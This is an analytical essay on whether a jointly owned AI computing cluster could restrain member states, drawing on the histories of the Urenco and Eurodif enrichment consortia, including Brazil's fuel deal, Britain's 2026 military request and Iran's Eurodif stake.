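# Scarce uranium enrichment, widely available AI compute, and what a jointly owned AI cluster could restrain

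## Enrichment, AI compute and the source of a consortium's leverage

A consortium is an organisation through which several states, or bodies they control, jointly own and govern a facility. States have sometimes pooled their money in this way to own sensitive facilities. Urenco, which has British, Dutch and German owners, enriches uranium for power stations, and Intelsat ran communications satellites for a large group of countries. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) governance now propose a consortium of states that would own a very large AI computing cluster and run it under agreed rules.

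They hope, among other things, that common ownership would keep members to those rules, but it could do so only if a member that broke them stood to lose something it could not easily get elsewhere. A shared AI cluster may not meet that condition as well as a shared enrichment plant, because AI compute is more widely available than uranium enrichment.

### What enrichment does

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the element with different masses. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, whose atoms split to release energy in a reactor, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, while weapons need about 90 per cent.

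The two isotopes are chemically identical, so enrichers exploit the small difference in mass. Every plant in operation today does this with gas centrifuges. Operators feed uranium hexafluoride gas into a tube that spins 50,000 to 70,000 times a minute. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall and the lighter ones collect nearer the middle. A single centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly and handles little of it, so operators connect many in series to reach a higher enrichment and many in parallel to get a larger flow. This arrangement is called a cascade, and it produces an enriched product and depleted "tails".

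The industry measures the effort in separative work units (SWU). Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give the formula:

$$\Delta U = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here P, W and F are the masses of product, tails and feed, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in that stream. The function V, which the physicist Paul Dirac derived, is zero for an even mixture and grows as the mixture gets purer in either direction. The result is in kilograms, although it measures separative work rather than an amount of material. Enrichment and ore are partial substitutes, because an operator can do more separative work to extract more uranium-235 from the same feed. One kilogram of uranium enriched to 5 per cent takes 7.9 SWU and 10.4 kilograms of natural uranium if the tails hold 0.25 per cent uranium-235, but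 8.9 SWU and 9.4 kilograms if they hold 0.20 per cent.

SWU measure both a plant's annual capacity and the amount of enrichment sold. In lecture notes from MIT, the cost of an enrichment job is the number of SWU times the price per SWU. A year's fuel for a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor takes about 140,000 SWU. A European centrifuge delivers 40 to 100 SWU a year, so supplying one reactor takes roughly 1,400 to 3,500 centrifuges.

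The same formula explains why governments worry about these plants. With tails at 0.25 per cent throughout, producing a kilogram of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium takes about 208 SWU. About 150 of those, or 72 per cent, go into reaching the first 5 per cent. Going from 5 to 90 per cent takes less work because the quantity of material shrinks at each step. By the World Nuclear Association's figures, a tonne of natural uranium yields 120 to 130 kilograms of reactor fuel, or 5.6 kilograms of weapons-grade metal.

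At 208 SWU a kilogram, the 140,000 SWU that fuel one reactor for a year would yield roughly 670 kilograms of 90 per cent uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as the amount from which a first bomb is possible. That makes about 24 such amounts a year, in line with the "dozens" of weapons that Wood and colleagues estimate. The operator can start turning fuel into weapons material within days, without building anything new, by feeding the plant's own product back into the machines. The IAEA's definition of an enrichment plant accordingly covers any plant with the essential equipment, whatever enrichment level it is meant to reach.

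### What an AI cluster does

AI compute is the processing capacity of specialised chips. A cluster is a large number of those chips wired together to work as a single system, usually inside one data centre. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a standard rack about two metres tall that holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts. Companies often quote the size of a site in megawatts because electricity is the main constraint on where they can build. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site operating in November 2026, run by Amazon and the AI developer Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, could supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computers, compared with the 800 or so that the city of San Diego draws on average. To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them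 into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

Developers use such a site in two ways. In training, they pass enormous amounts of data through a model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The result is a file containing those weights. Training compute is measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Grok 4, a 2025 model from the company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's data centre at Abilene in Texas, which costs about 32 billion dollars and takes around two years to build, has a planned capacity of 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. At that rate it could perform as many operations as Grok 4's training took in about three days, though in practice chips run well below their theoretical peak. The compute behind the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, so the term "frontier-scale" needs a figure to be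 informative.

The other use of AI compute is running a finished model, which the industry calls inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but the total becomes large with hundreds of millions of users. The same chips can do both jobs, and an operator can divide one site among many customers. Most research compute goes to experiments before the run that produces a named model, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. A consortium that supervised only the final run would therefore see a minority of the compute used to develop the model.

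### The compute–uranium analogy

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares uranium enrichment and AI compute in an appendix. Miners and mills turn ore into yellowcake, a concentrate that enrichers turn into low- or high-enriched uranium. Chip factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models of lower or higher capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, lead to products with peaceful and harmful uses, and have points where an authority could count and inspect what passes through.

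A footnote corrects this comparison, which taken literally puts chips in the place of uranium. Uranium is processed, whereas chips process data, so a chip is more like a centrifuge and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. The corrected version is more useful for thinking about consortia because it makes a jointly owned cluster the counterpart of a jointly owned enrichment plant, and a state that exports chips the counterpart of a state that exports centrifuges.

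Sastry and colleagues mainly take the comparison as encouragement that chips can be monitored. Nuclear authorities keep accounts of material, put serial numbers on equipment and send inspectors, and similar measures could track advanced chips from factory to data centre. Every threat to withhold compute relies on chips being physical objects, which a seller can refuse to hand over much more easily than data or algorithms.

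They acknowledge that the comparison between enrichment and AI compute has limits. Enriched uranium has few uses and a capable model has very many, so an inspector can infer less about intentions from AI equipment. Chips also give off no radiation, which much of nuclear inspection relies on measuring. Their last point seems the most serious. Knowing how a bomb works has rarely been enough for a state to build one, because it still needed the fissile material. But anyone with moderate expertise can download the weights of a released model and avoid the cost of training. A freely available model that is nearly as good therefore gives a consortium member another way to do without the consortium.

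In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024), one of Sastry's co-authors, extends the analogy to institutions. Belfield proposes an international agency modelled on the IAEA to set and check safety rules, and an agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under which only states that follow the rules may import advanced chips. States would be rewarded with access to chips and punished by losing it. Belfield argues that this threat would remain effective because chips go out of date within a few years or even months, so a state could not stockpile them and then leave the agreement.

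Belfield also describes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together. The usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but Belfield thinks it a poor one because particle physics has little military use and frontier AI has a lot. A closer model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners get more or less technology, and earlier or later delivery, depending on what they pay. Belfield also lists Intelsat as a precedent. The main reason to pool resources is cost. Belfield expects that a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP could be possible by 2030, using tens of millions of H100-equivalents and costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Few states could match such a run alone. Belfield accepts that the proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, made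 such clusters unnecessary.

### Buying fuel and renting a cluster

An electricity company that buys enrichment sends natural uranium to the plant, pays for a number of separative work units (SWU) and gets back enriched uranium, but it does not operate the cascade. To make weapons material, it would still need its own plant to enrich the uranium from 5 to 90 per cent. Part-owners can also be denied the technology. Eurodif, a consortium with a plant in France, gave its foreign partners a share of the output but no access to the technology. According to the World Nuclear Association, Urenco's shareholders and host countries have no access to its centrifuge technology either.

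Someone who rents a cluster gets much more than that. The tenant can log in from another country, decide what the chips compute, and take away the model weights. The nuclear equivalent would be renting the centrifuge cascade, choosing the enrichment level and taking away the product. Distance is hardly an obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to go from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a long answer. Cloud companies rent chips by the hour, and large developers sign contracts that last years. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

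Sastry and colleagues do not list rental among the limits of their analogy, although elsewhere in the same paper they suggest that cloud providers should report large training jobs. It belongs near the top of the list, because it gives a member of an AI consortium an alternative that a shareholder in an enrichment plant never had. That alternative is somewhat insecure, since a cloud provider can cut off a customer immediately, while a reactor operator with next year's fuel in storage can keep running during a dispute with its supplier. Hourly prices for a few chips are also poor evidence that a government could rent a hundred thousand of them for three months, particularly if it had just fallen out with its partners. The providers are mostly private and mostly under United States law. In the 500 systems behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies held more than 80 per cent of the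 performance and the United States hosted about 75 per cent.

### Leverage and the outside option

Leverage is the ability to make a party accept a condition it would otherwise refuse by threatening to withhold something it needs. A consortium's leverage over a member depends on the member's outside option, which is its best alternative to membership after accounting for cost, delay and risk. The member will accept conditions until their burden exceeds how much more membership is worth than that alternative, at which point it is better off leaving.

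Suppose a state values its membership of a joint cluster at 100 units. It could instead rent compute worth 90 from a cloud company at an extra cost of 15, so its outside option is worth 75. It will therefore accept inspections, forbidden uses and delayed training runs as long as together they reduce the value of membership by no more than 25. If cloud prices drop and the extra cost falls to 5, the outside option rises to 85 and the limit falls to 15. The consortium then loses two-fifths of its leverage, even though the cluster is as good as before and its rules haven't changed.

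The leverage a facility gives depends on whether its users have alternatives, more than on how much it is worth. A cluster could be very valuable to its members and still restrain none of them, if each could rent something nearly as good. Enrichment can give a great deal of leverage even though it is fairly cheap. At the spot price of March 2022, 92 dollars per SWU, a year's enrichment for a large reactor cost about 13 million dollars, and enrichment makes up only about 5 per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity. But a reactor with no fuel produces nothing, so a state with no other supplier would accept painful terms to keep its supply.

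Wood and colleagues calculate that even if a national enrichment plant cost three times the market rate, it would add less than 10 per cent to the final cost of nuclear power, an increase they call a small insurance premium. Once a state can build centrifuges, then, expense will do little to keep it inside a shared plant. The difficulty of getting the technology and the years it takes to make it work might keep it there. But a member that sees a dispute coming can start building early, and the leverage that delay gives the consortium falls a little with every year of construction.

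This account is only a rough guide to how states behave. It gives the most that a member would accept, and the members may well settle on less. Limits will also differ between members. The member with the strongest domestic industry will usually have the lowest limit, and it may be the one the others most want to restrain. States also have motives that are hard to include in such a calculation. Wood and colleagues describe centrifuges as a mark of power and prestige in the Middle East, and report that some states acquired them partly in protest at rules they thought unfair. A government that thinks this way may leave even when leaving looks worse than staying. Counting prestige as part of the value of the outside option keeps the calculation valid, but makes that value much harder to estimate in advance.

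### Whom the leverage reaches, and who holds it

Claims that a consortium "restrains" states tend not to distinguish between members, customers and outsiders. Members own a share and usually have a vote, while customers buy the output but have no vote. A joint facility has the least influence over outsiders, who neither own a share nor buy the output, because it can only refuse them what they already do without. A single AI cluster would leave many states outside, since even the 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held only about 15 per cent of the AI compute delivered worldwide by late 2025.

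Different parties may also hold the power to withhold. The consortium can expel a member or cut its allocation if the other members vote for it, but they may hesitate to set a precedent that could later apply to them. The state hosting the plant or cluster can block a shipment or shut off the electricity, regardless of the founding agreement. Hosts' powers vary, however. The United States has regulatory control over Urenco's plant in New Mexico but no say in its management, according to the World Nuclear Association. Upstream suppliers can withhold the machines needed to build the facility, which they design, make and export. Some nuclear suppliers coordinate through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines include special arrangements for exporting enrichment plants, according to the IAEA's summary.

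A consortium can be credited with restraint that comes from someone else's leverage. For example, access to advanced chips is a key incentive for joining all four institutions Belfield describes, including the joint project. The states that control chip exports would have the leverage this gives even without a joint cluster, though a cluster might make using it more acceptable or spread its benefits more widely.

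To judge a consortium's leverage, one has to ask what was scarce, who held it, how long a member would have needed to find or build an alternative, and whether the holder was ever willing to withhold it. A supplier that refuses loses a customer and perhaps an ally, and gives every other customer a reason to start building an alternative. The record of the ordinary fuel market does not settle the matter. Wood and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the market had worked when supplier and client were friends, and that no state had yet been seen supplying nuclear fuel to an enemy.

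## Urenco: a shared plant owned by states that could have built their own

### American supply and the European reason to build

In the 1960s a country outside the communist bloc that wanted enriched uranium for its power stations could in practice buy it only from the United States, which had built three huge plants for its weapons programme. The plants used gaseous diffusion, an older method that pumps the gas through porous barriers and consumes a lot of electricity. In 1964 the United States stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons, which left capacity for civil customers. Britain and France had also built diffusion plants for weapons, but smaller ones. *URENCO 1970‒2020*, published by the Laka Foundation, an anti-nuclear documentation centre in the Netherlands, describes enrichment before 1970 as mainly an American and Soviet monopoly.

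This gave Washington leverage over foreign buyers, who had to promise to use the fuel peacefully and accept inspections. Many also needed American consent before they reprocessed spent fuel to extract its plutonium. Few refused these terms, because the fuel was cheap and nobody else was selling it.

Washington also tried to stop other countries from getting centrifuges. Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* reports that American officials ruled against a Brazilian attempt to buy them from West Germany in 1954. By 1960 American officials had agreed with the British, Germans and Dutch to keep the technology secret. Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* recounts that John McCone, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, knew secrecy might fail but thought it "worth trying". The policy kept the number of countries with centrifuges small, but it did much less to restrain the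 three European governments, whose engineers already had them.

Dependence on American enrichment plants gave those governments a reason to build their own. Their electricity companies were ordering reactors that ran only on enriched fuel, so each new power station would increase that dependence. The preamble to the treaty they signed in 1970 refers to the rapid growth they expected in nuclear power and the importance of having substantial enrichment capacity in Europe.

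In the summer of 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new enrichment contracts because it had already promised all of its plants' output. It also made some existing contracts conditional, including ones for reactors that Brazil was planning. Europeans had signed the Urenco treaty four years earlier, so the closure can't explain why they founded it. But customers learned from the closure that the dominant supplier could fail them even without a political quarrel, and some took their business to Urenco and to Eurodif, the French-led consortium. The Soviet Union had also begun selling enrichment to western electricity companies.

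American leverage shrank as these alternatives appeared. In 1978 Congress passed a law that called for an American right of consent over the reprocessing of American-supplied fuel. The European Community did not agree, and for years successive presidents renewed an exemption rather than cut off supplies.

### The Treaty of Almelo

British, Dutch and West German ministers agreed in London on 11 March 1969 to set up a joint enrichment company. According to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, each country would build its own pilot plant. Britain chose Capenhurst, the site of its diffusion plant. West Germany put its plant beside the Dutch one at Almelo, in the Netherlands, for political reasons. The three governments signed their treaty at Almelo on 4 March 1970. The UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971) contains the full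 text. Three industrial partners, one from each country, then founded Urenco Ltd in 1971, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*.

Article I entitles each government, or companies it nominates, to an equal share in the venture. Article II sets up a Joint Committee, where each government has one representative and one vote, and all decisions must be unanimous. The committee approves the sites of major plants and any change in the ownership of the joint companies, and it can issue directives that the companies must carry out. It also decides on any proposal to send the venture's information, equipment or materials outside the three countries, or to license the technology there, so a single government can block an export.

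Because the committee must decide unanimously, it can block actions more easily than it can start them. It has little power over its own members, since a government accused of breaking the rules can veto any measure aimed at it. The treaty has no procedure for expelling a member and does not allow the committee to cut off a member's fuel as a punishment. Under Article III, the companies must use their best endeavours to meet every order from customers in the three countries, and they are bound to meet it if the customer's government, or firms on its territory, will provide whatever extra money the partners don't. Urenco's founders thus largely ruled out cutting off a member's supply, the threat that is supposed to give a consortium its leverage.

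In Article VI, the governments make two promises about peaceful use. The first is that nothing they obtain through the collaboration will help any non-nuclear-weapon state acquire nuclear weapons. This category covers every state that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so it includes West Germany and the Netherlands but not Britain. The second promise is that the joint companies will not produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons at any site, including those in Britain. Under Article VII, inspectors check compliance with both promises.

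Article III bars members from exploiting the gas centrifuge commercially except through the collaboration. A member that wants to start a new research programme with a commercial aim must first offer it to the joint company, and may go ahead alone only if the company has not accepted within four months. It must then offer the results to the company on fair terms and wait another four months before using them. These rules protect the company from competition by its own members, but they don't mention non-commercial plants, such as one that makes fuel for a navy.

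The treaty took effect on 19 July 1971 and allowed a member to give a year's notice of withdrawal after ten years, so no member could give notice before July 1981 or leave before July 1982. Under Article XVII, the rules on secrecy, peaceful use and inspection continue to apply after a withdrawal until the parties make other provision. A departing government would lose its say in the company but still owe its partners the promises that matter most for weapons. Unlike leverage, this restraint relies on a state keeping its word after it has stopped receiving anything in return.

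### The sale to Brazil

Brazil tested the export veto within a few years. In June 1975, a year after the Americans had put its fuel supply in doubt, it signed an agreement with West Germany for up to eight reactors, a reprocessing plant and an enrichment plant. Urenco was to supply enriched uranium for the first two reactors. Brazil had not joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a country with spent fuel and a reprocessing plant can separate plutonium for a bomb.

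The West German government badly wanted the sale, because Brazil was unlikely to buy reactors from a country that couldn't arrange fuel for them. Britain wanted the order for Urenco. But many members of the Dutch parliament objected and wanted Brazil to place any plutonium extracted from the fuel in an internationally controlled storage system, which did not exist at the time.

The Dutch had a strong legal position. West Germany and Britain couldn't bypass them by enriching the uranium at Capenhurst, or at a new plant in Germany, because the committee has to agree unanimously to the export of materials from any of the three countries. They also couldn't threaten to leave soon, because when the dispute peaked in 1978 the earliest exit was four years away. But refusing would have hurt the Dutch too. It would have wrecked the most important nuclear export of West Germany, a larger partner, and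 made Urenco look unreliable to every other customer just as it was trying to win business from the Americans.

The Dutch government settled for a condition that plutonium from the fuel would go into supervised storage. It consented in 1978, after Brazil had accepted this, though the storage arrangements were still to be worked out. Without the Dutch veto, Brazil would probably have got its fuel on the looser terms that West Germany and Britain were ready to accept.

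The veto didn't cover the rest of the German–Brazilian agreement. The reprocessing plant was outside the Almelo treaty. So was the enrichment plant, because it was to use the jet nozzle, a German method of separating isotopes without centrifuges. The Dutch could therefore attach terms to the least worrying part of the agreement, fuel enriched to a few per cent, but had no vote on the transfer of technology that might have helped Brazil make weapons material. Brazil's nuclear programme ran short of money, and the first of the two reactors did not start up until 2000. Brazil also secretly developed its own centrifuges, and announced in 1987 that it could enrich uranium.

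Joint ownership restrained West Germany and Britain as exporters in this dispute, which is often cited as evidence that it restrains states. Through them, it also constrained a customer that had few other suppliers. It did not restrain what the three owners did with enrichment at home. The dispute must have strengthened the German case for a plant on German soil, and Urenco opened one at Gronau in 1985.

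### Britain's request of 2026

Urenco faced a harder test when one of its owners wanted the technology for its own armed forces. On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to help "re-establish a nuclear fuel cycle for reactor fuel for defence purposes". The fuel is for submarines, whose reactors use weapons-grade uranium. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program*, Britain made its own highly enriched uranium at Capenhurst until 1962 and has relied on the United States ever since. The United States stopped producing the material entirely in 1992, has no plant that can make it, and has only recently ordered a pilot plant. The panel thinks Britain made the request because it doubts future American supply.

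Britain thus has one friendly supplier whose future output is uncertain, much as the Europeans did in the 1960s, but it already owns a third of Urenco.

The Almelo treaty does little to stop Britain from making weapons-grade uranium for submarine fuel. It bars Urenco from making such uranium for weapons, but the International Panel on Fissile Materials concludes that this ban would not legally prevent production for submarines, even at the existing Capenhurst plant. Inspection would not be much of an obstacle either, because Britain, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, could lawfully withdraw military material from international safeguards. The panel nevertheless doubts that the other owners would accept military production inside a company created for civil purposes, and it thinks a separate British plant would be more practical. The rule against commercial exploitation outside the venture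 would not apply to that plant, because it would not be commercial.

Article IV of the treaty complicates this reading. In the UK Government text, it forbids a member to use information transferred to it under the agreement for anything except the collaboration, "except as may otherwise be agreed". Britain could presumably still use what its own engineers knew in 1970. But if a modern military plant relied on information from its partners, Britain would seem to need their agreement, so it matters whether they have already given it.

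The Dutch government says Britain has had this right from the start. On the day of the announcement, Foreign Minister Berendsen wrote to parliament that Britain had, when Urenco was founded, reserved the possibility of using the company's technology for national defence (Berendsen, 2026, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*). He added that Urenco was obliged to cooperate, that this was compatible with international law, and that the British plan contributed to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. The International Panel on Fissile Materials could not establish whether anyone had recorded the reservation at the time. The Dutch government said it could not publish further details, and gave no sign that it would ask parliament to approve the request.

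The partners do have a practical way to refuse. Urenco no longer makes its own centrifuges but gets them from the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which it owns equally with the French company Orano under the 2005 Treaty of Cardiff. The treaty guarantees its members a supply of centrifuges, but the panel reads this guarantee as not covering a British military plant. Neither of the two treaty committees has explicit power to deny a member centrifuges, but the Dutch, German and French sides could still block delivery through their votes inside the companies. Because that would be an internal corporate matter, the public might never hear about it. The panel thinks France is extremely unlikely to block delivery, since its own enrichment plant uses ETC centrifuges and supplies uranium for naval reactors, though at low enrichment.

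Germany is the least predictable of the three and had made no public statement on the request when the panel wrote. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen bei der Uranium Enrichment Company* (2026) records that in March 2026, before the announcement, the federal government told members of parliament that it supervised Urenco on non-proliferation together with its partners, but that business decisions were for the company. Two electricity companies, RWE and E.ON, hold the German third of the shares. In August, Urenco confirmed to Wyputta that the request concerned the Capenhurst site (*Deutscher Urananreicherer*, 2026).

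Then in November 2026 the German press reported that the federal government wanted to buy that third itself. The price would be about 4 billion euros, according to Nieuws.nl's *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026). *Die Welt* reported that the motive was geostrategic, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Berichte* (2026). *Tysklands energiplan* (Stenlund, 2026), citing *Handelsblatt*, describes the aim as securing European control of an important fuel producer that also has a central role in Britain's nuclear deterrent. Mona Neubaur, the economy minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, whose ministry regulates the Gronau plant, told Wyputta (2026), in *Atomare Rüstung*, that the reports left her stunned. She objected to federal support for a shift from energy towards military use.

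If the purchase goes ahead, the German government will cast the German shareholder's votes directly. It could vote against the British plan, although its reported motives don't suggest that it wants to.

### Where the restraint came from

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands each had a centrifuge programme before Urenco existed, so the fear of losing enrichment would have been a weak restraint on them. Proposals for shared facilities still often give joint ownership some of the credit for the fact that none of the three has used Urenco's plants to make a bomb.

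West Germany was probably restrained mostly by commitments other than Urenco. It had renounced the manufacture of nuclear weapons in 1954, as a condition of joining the western alliance, and it relied on American troops and warheads for its defence. The Almelo treaty added a peaceful-use promise that took effect in 1971, nearly four years before West Germany ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Politics also constrained West Germany. It had put its pilot plant across the Dutch border for political reasons, and it was not free to announce a national enrichment plant, even if its engineers could build one. Its neighbours' acceptance was harder to obtain than centrifuges, and the consortium gave it a form of enrichment they would tolerate.

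Britain had different motives. *Spinning into Europe* (2002), an article based on British government records, links London's interest in the project to its campaign to join the Common Market. It argues that Harold Wilson's government hoped to weaken France's lead in Europe and loosen French ties with West Germany by offering centrifuge collaboration only to the Dutch and West Germans. On this account, fuel supply was secondary to diplomacy. The explanation is persuasive about how the venture began but less so about why it lasted, since Britain stayed in Urenco after entering the Common Market in 1973 and after leaving the European Union in 2020.

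Shared cost explains more of that. The treaty contains special rules for the period in which the partners built their first 350 tonnes of annual separative work, or 350,000 SWU, enough for two or three large reactors. The early centrifuges delivered 1 SWU a year or less, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so this capacity would have required at least 350,000 of them. By 2004 the partners had models approaching 100 SWU a year, which would cut the number to about 3,500. Three national teams might each have developed such machines eventually, but they would have paid for the research three times over, and each would have had a smaller home market from which to recover the money.

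The historian John Krige gives more weight to American power than this account does. In *Sharing Knowledge, Shaping Europe* (2016), he examines how Washington used its technological lead to steer western Europe towards joint projects and away from national nuclear weapons. He argues that this succeeded only where harder forms of power backed it. Krige has also written about how far British and American knowledge of the centrifuge had become mixed, which gave Washington grounds to claim a say before London shared its designs. The Atomic Energy Commission was following the matter, and wrote to the congressional committee on atomic energy about the British centrifuge in August 1969, as a document reproduced by Bunk shows. If Krige is right, scarcity did restrain the founders, but the scarce things were American protection and goodwill, which they could not easily replace and which the United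 States controlled from outside the consortium.

The strongest evidence for the opposing view, that the consortium itself held something scarce, comes from its later history. An annex to the treaty gave the joint companies the rights to everything the joint research programme produced. The national programmes of the 1960s were absorbed or fell behind, and the best centrifuges now come from ETC. In 1970, Britain could have built its own enrichment plant with machines close to the best available. If its partners refused to supply it in 2026, it would probably have to start with designs decades out of date or spend years developing new ones. Urenco's owners had little leverage over one another when they began, but they gained it by working together.

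So far they have not used it against Britain. The Dutch parliament fought for years over low-enriched fuel for Brazil, but when Britain, an ally, requested weapons-grade submarine fuel, the Dutch government endorsed the plan on the day Urenco announced the request.

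## Eurodif and Iran: a shareholder that could not get its uranium

Eurodif was a larger consortium than Urenco, with a plant in southern France. France was the only owner that could enrich uranium on an industrial scale. Iran bought into Eurodif in 1975 and never received any enriched uranium from it. Iranian officials still cite this as a reason to enrich at home, but they usually leave out that Iran cancelled its purchases before the first delivery was due.

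### A French plant with foreign shareholders

According to a report to the French Senate (Genton 1980, *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*), Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands took part in the first discussions about Eurodif but left because they preferred centrifuges. France wanted to use gaseous diffusion, which it had mastered at its Pierrelatte plant. It founded Eurodif in November 1973, and after Sweden dropped out, France's partners were Belgium, Italy and Spain.

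The partners argued over where to build the plant. The Italian and Belgian sites were at least as good as the French one economically and technically, and Italy offered larger tax breaks. France won because its Atomic Energy Commission was promoting the project and owned the process. According to Genton, French firms won three-quarters of the orders for the 15-billion-franc plant, and the secrets of the diffusion barriers were easier to protect. France also avoided the political risk of depending on a foreign country for a crucial part of its fuel supply, a risk the other shareholders had to accept.

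Eurodif's plant was due to reach 10.8 million separative work units (SWU) a year in 1982, enough for about a hundred 900-megawatt reactors. Urenco expected to have 1.2 million by 1985. Each Eurodif shareholder could take output in proportion to its share of the capital.

Eurodif was an ordinary French company, with no founding treaty like Urenco's. France, Belgium and Spain signed an intergovernmental convention on it only in March 1980, after Iran had stopped paying. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* notes that French law alone governed the plant's operation, and that the other partners found it hard to judge decisions such as new investment because they lacked access to the technology.

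### What Iran bought

France needed money when Iran joined Eurodif. The oil price rise of 1973–74 had pushed up its import bill just as it was planning more than 50 reactors, which the state electricity company could not pay for alone. *Oil for Atoms* (2022), a history based on French and American archives, describes a meeting in Zurich in February 1974 at which the shah suggested exchanging Iranian oil for French nuclear technology. Iran had the leverage at that stage because West Germany, Italy, Japan and others were competing for the same oil and money, so the French negotiator, Jean Blancard, had little choice but to accept the shah's terms.

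The two countries signed the main contracts on 23 February 1975. In one, the Iranian state agreed to lend the French Atomic Energy Commission a billion dollars, and the French state guaranteed repayment. In another, the French commission and its Iranian counterpart created a joint company, Sofidif, to be owned 60 per cent by the French side and 40 per cent by the Iranian side. Sofidif took 25 per cent of Eurodif, which gave Iran an indirect stake of 10 per cent. In *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989), France's highest civil court found that Iran was entitled to the same share of the enriched uranium.

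But Iran had no supply contract of its own with Eurodif. In November 1975 Eurodif reserved a quarter of its output for Sofidif, and a separate protocol divided that quarter between Sofidif's French and Iranian shareholders (Paris Court of Appeal, 1986). Iran's uranium therefore had to pass through Sofidif, which had a French majority. France also controlled Eurodif itself, holding 36.53 per cent directly and another 15 per cent through Sofidif.

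Some accounts describe the loan as payment for the shares. NTI's *Iran Nuclear Overview*, for example, says Iran paid a billion dollars for its stake in 1976. The courts treated the money as a loan made under the 1975 agreement, so France had to repay it whatever happened to the shares. Sources also describe a second payment differently. Arms Control Today reports that Iran paid 180 million dollars in 1977 for future enrichment, while the Paris Court of Appeal lists a loan of 943 million francs to Eurodif in July 1977. That was about 190 million dollars at the exchange rate of the time, so the two are probably the same transaction.

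A tenth of Eurodif's output at full capacity would have been 1.08 million SWU a year, enough for seven or eight 1,000-megawatt reactors. France was to supply five reactors, according to PBS (2010). The shah's government was planning for many more, and it also took 20 per cent of Coredif, a company set up to study and perhaps build a second plant, according to a 1977 American report cited in Barzashka's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*.

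### Iran cancels, and France keeps the money

The government that took power in the revolution of early 1979 did not want the shah's nuclear programme. Iran stopped telling Eurodif how much enrichment it needed and stopped paying what it owed as a shareholder and customer. In June it told Eurodif's board that it would not honour its purchases, and in July it confirmed in a final telex that it was ending the cooperation contract. Under the contracts, Iran was due to send its first natural uranium to the plant in June 1980 and receive its first enriched uranium in January 1981, about a year and a half after it cancelled.

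Italy had also ordered more enrichment than it could use, because its reactor programme was running late. It negotiated a cut in its stake from 25 to 16.25 per cent. Iran stopped paying and made contradictory statements about whether it wanted to keep its shares.

Eurodif put its loss at more than 9 billion francs from 1981 to 1990, roughly twice the value of Iran's loan. In October 1979 a Paris commercial court allowed Eurodif and Sofidif to freeze the repayments France owed Iran. An appeal court lifted the freeze in 1982 because of state immunity, but the Court of Cassation overturned that ruling in 1984 and finally upheld the freeze in 1989.

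The companies also went to arbitration, and in 1985 the arbitrators found that Sofidif deserved compensation. The Paris Court of Appeal annulled the award the next year because the arbitrators had ruled on the merits without first settling which contracts they had authority over. This ruling favored Iran, so the French side of the dispute was not entirely united.

The governments were also negotiating, and in late October 1986 they initialled an agreement on the loan. French officials had repeatedly said they hoped a settlement would lead Iran to help free French hostages in Lebanon, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan* (1986). France repaid 330 million dollars, and in May 1987 Iran's parliament agreed to send the rest of the loan dispute to international arbitration, as MEES's *Financial and Banking News* (1987) reported. Iran wanted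 the frozen loan repaid, and France seems to have used this mainly to recover its companies' losses and free its citizens, rather than to limit Iran's nuclear work.

The final settlement came at the end of 1991. Iran received 1.6 billion dollars in all, covering the loan and interest. The French firms got compensation, partly from an export insurer. Iran kept its indirect stake in Eurodif.

### Who refused to deliver

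By then Iran had changed its mind about nuclear power and was asking for enriched uranium under the old contract. According to Arms Control Today, the French government refused to supply any and said the contract had expired in 1990. The date is plausible, since in 1980 Eurodif had calculated its losses for a period ending in 1990. Iran could answer that the founding agreement tied the right to uranium to its shareholding, which it still had. But the settlement appears to have ended that argument, since the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) stated that under the 1991 agreements Iran had no right to take enriched uranium and no access to technology.

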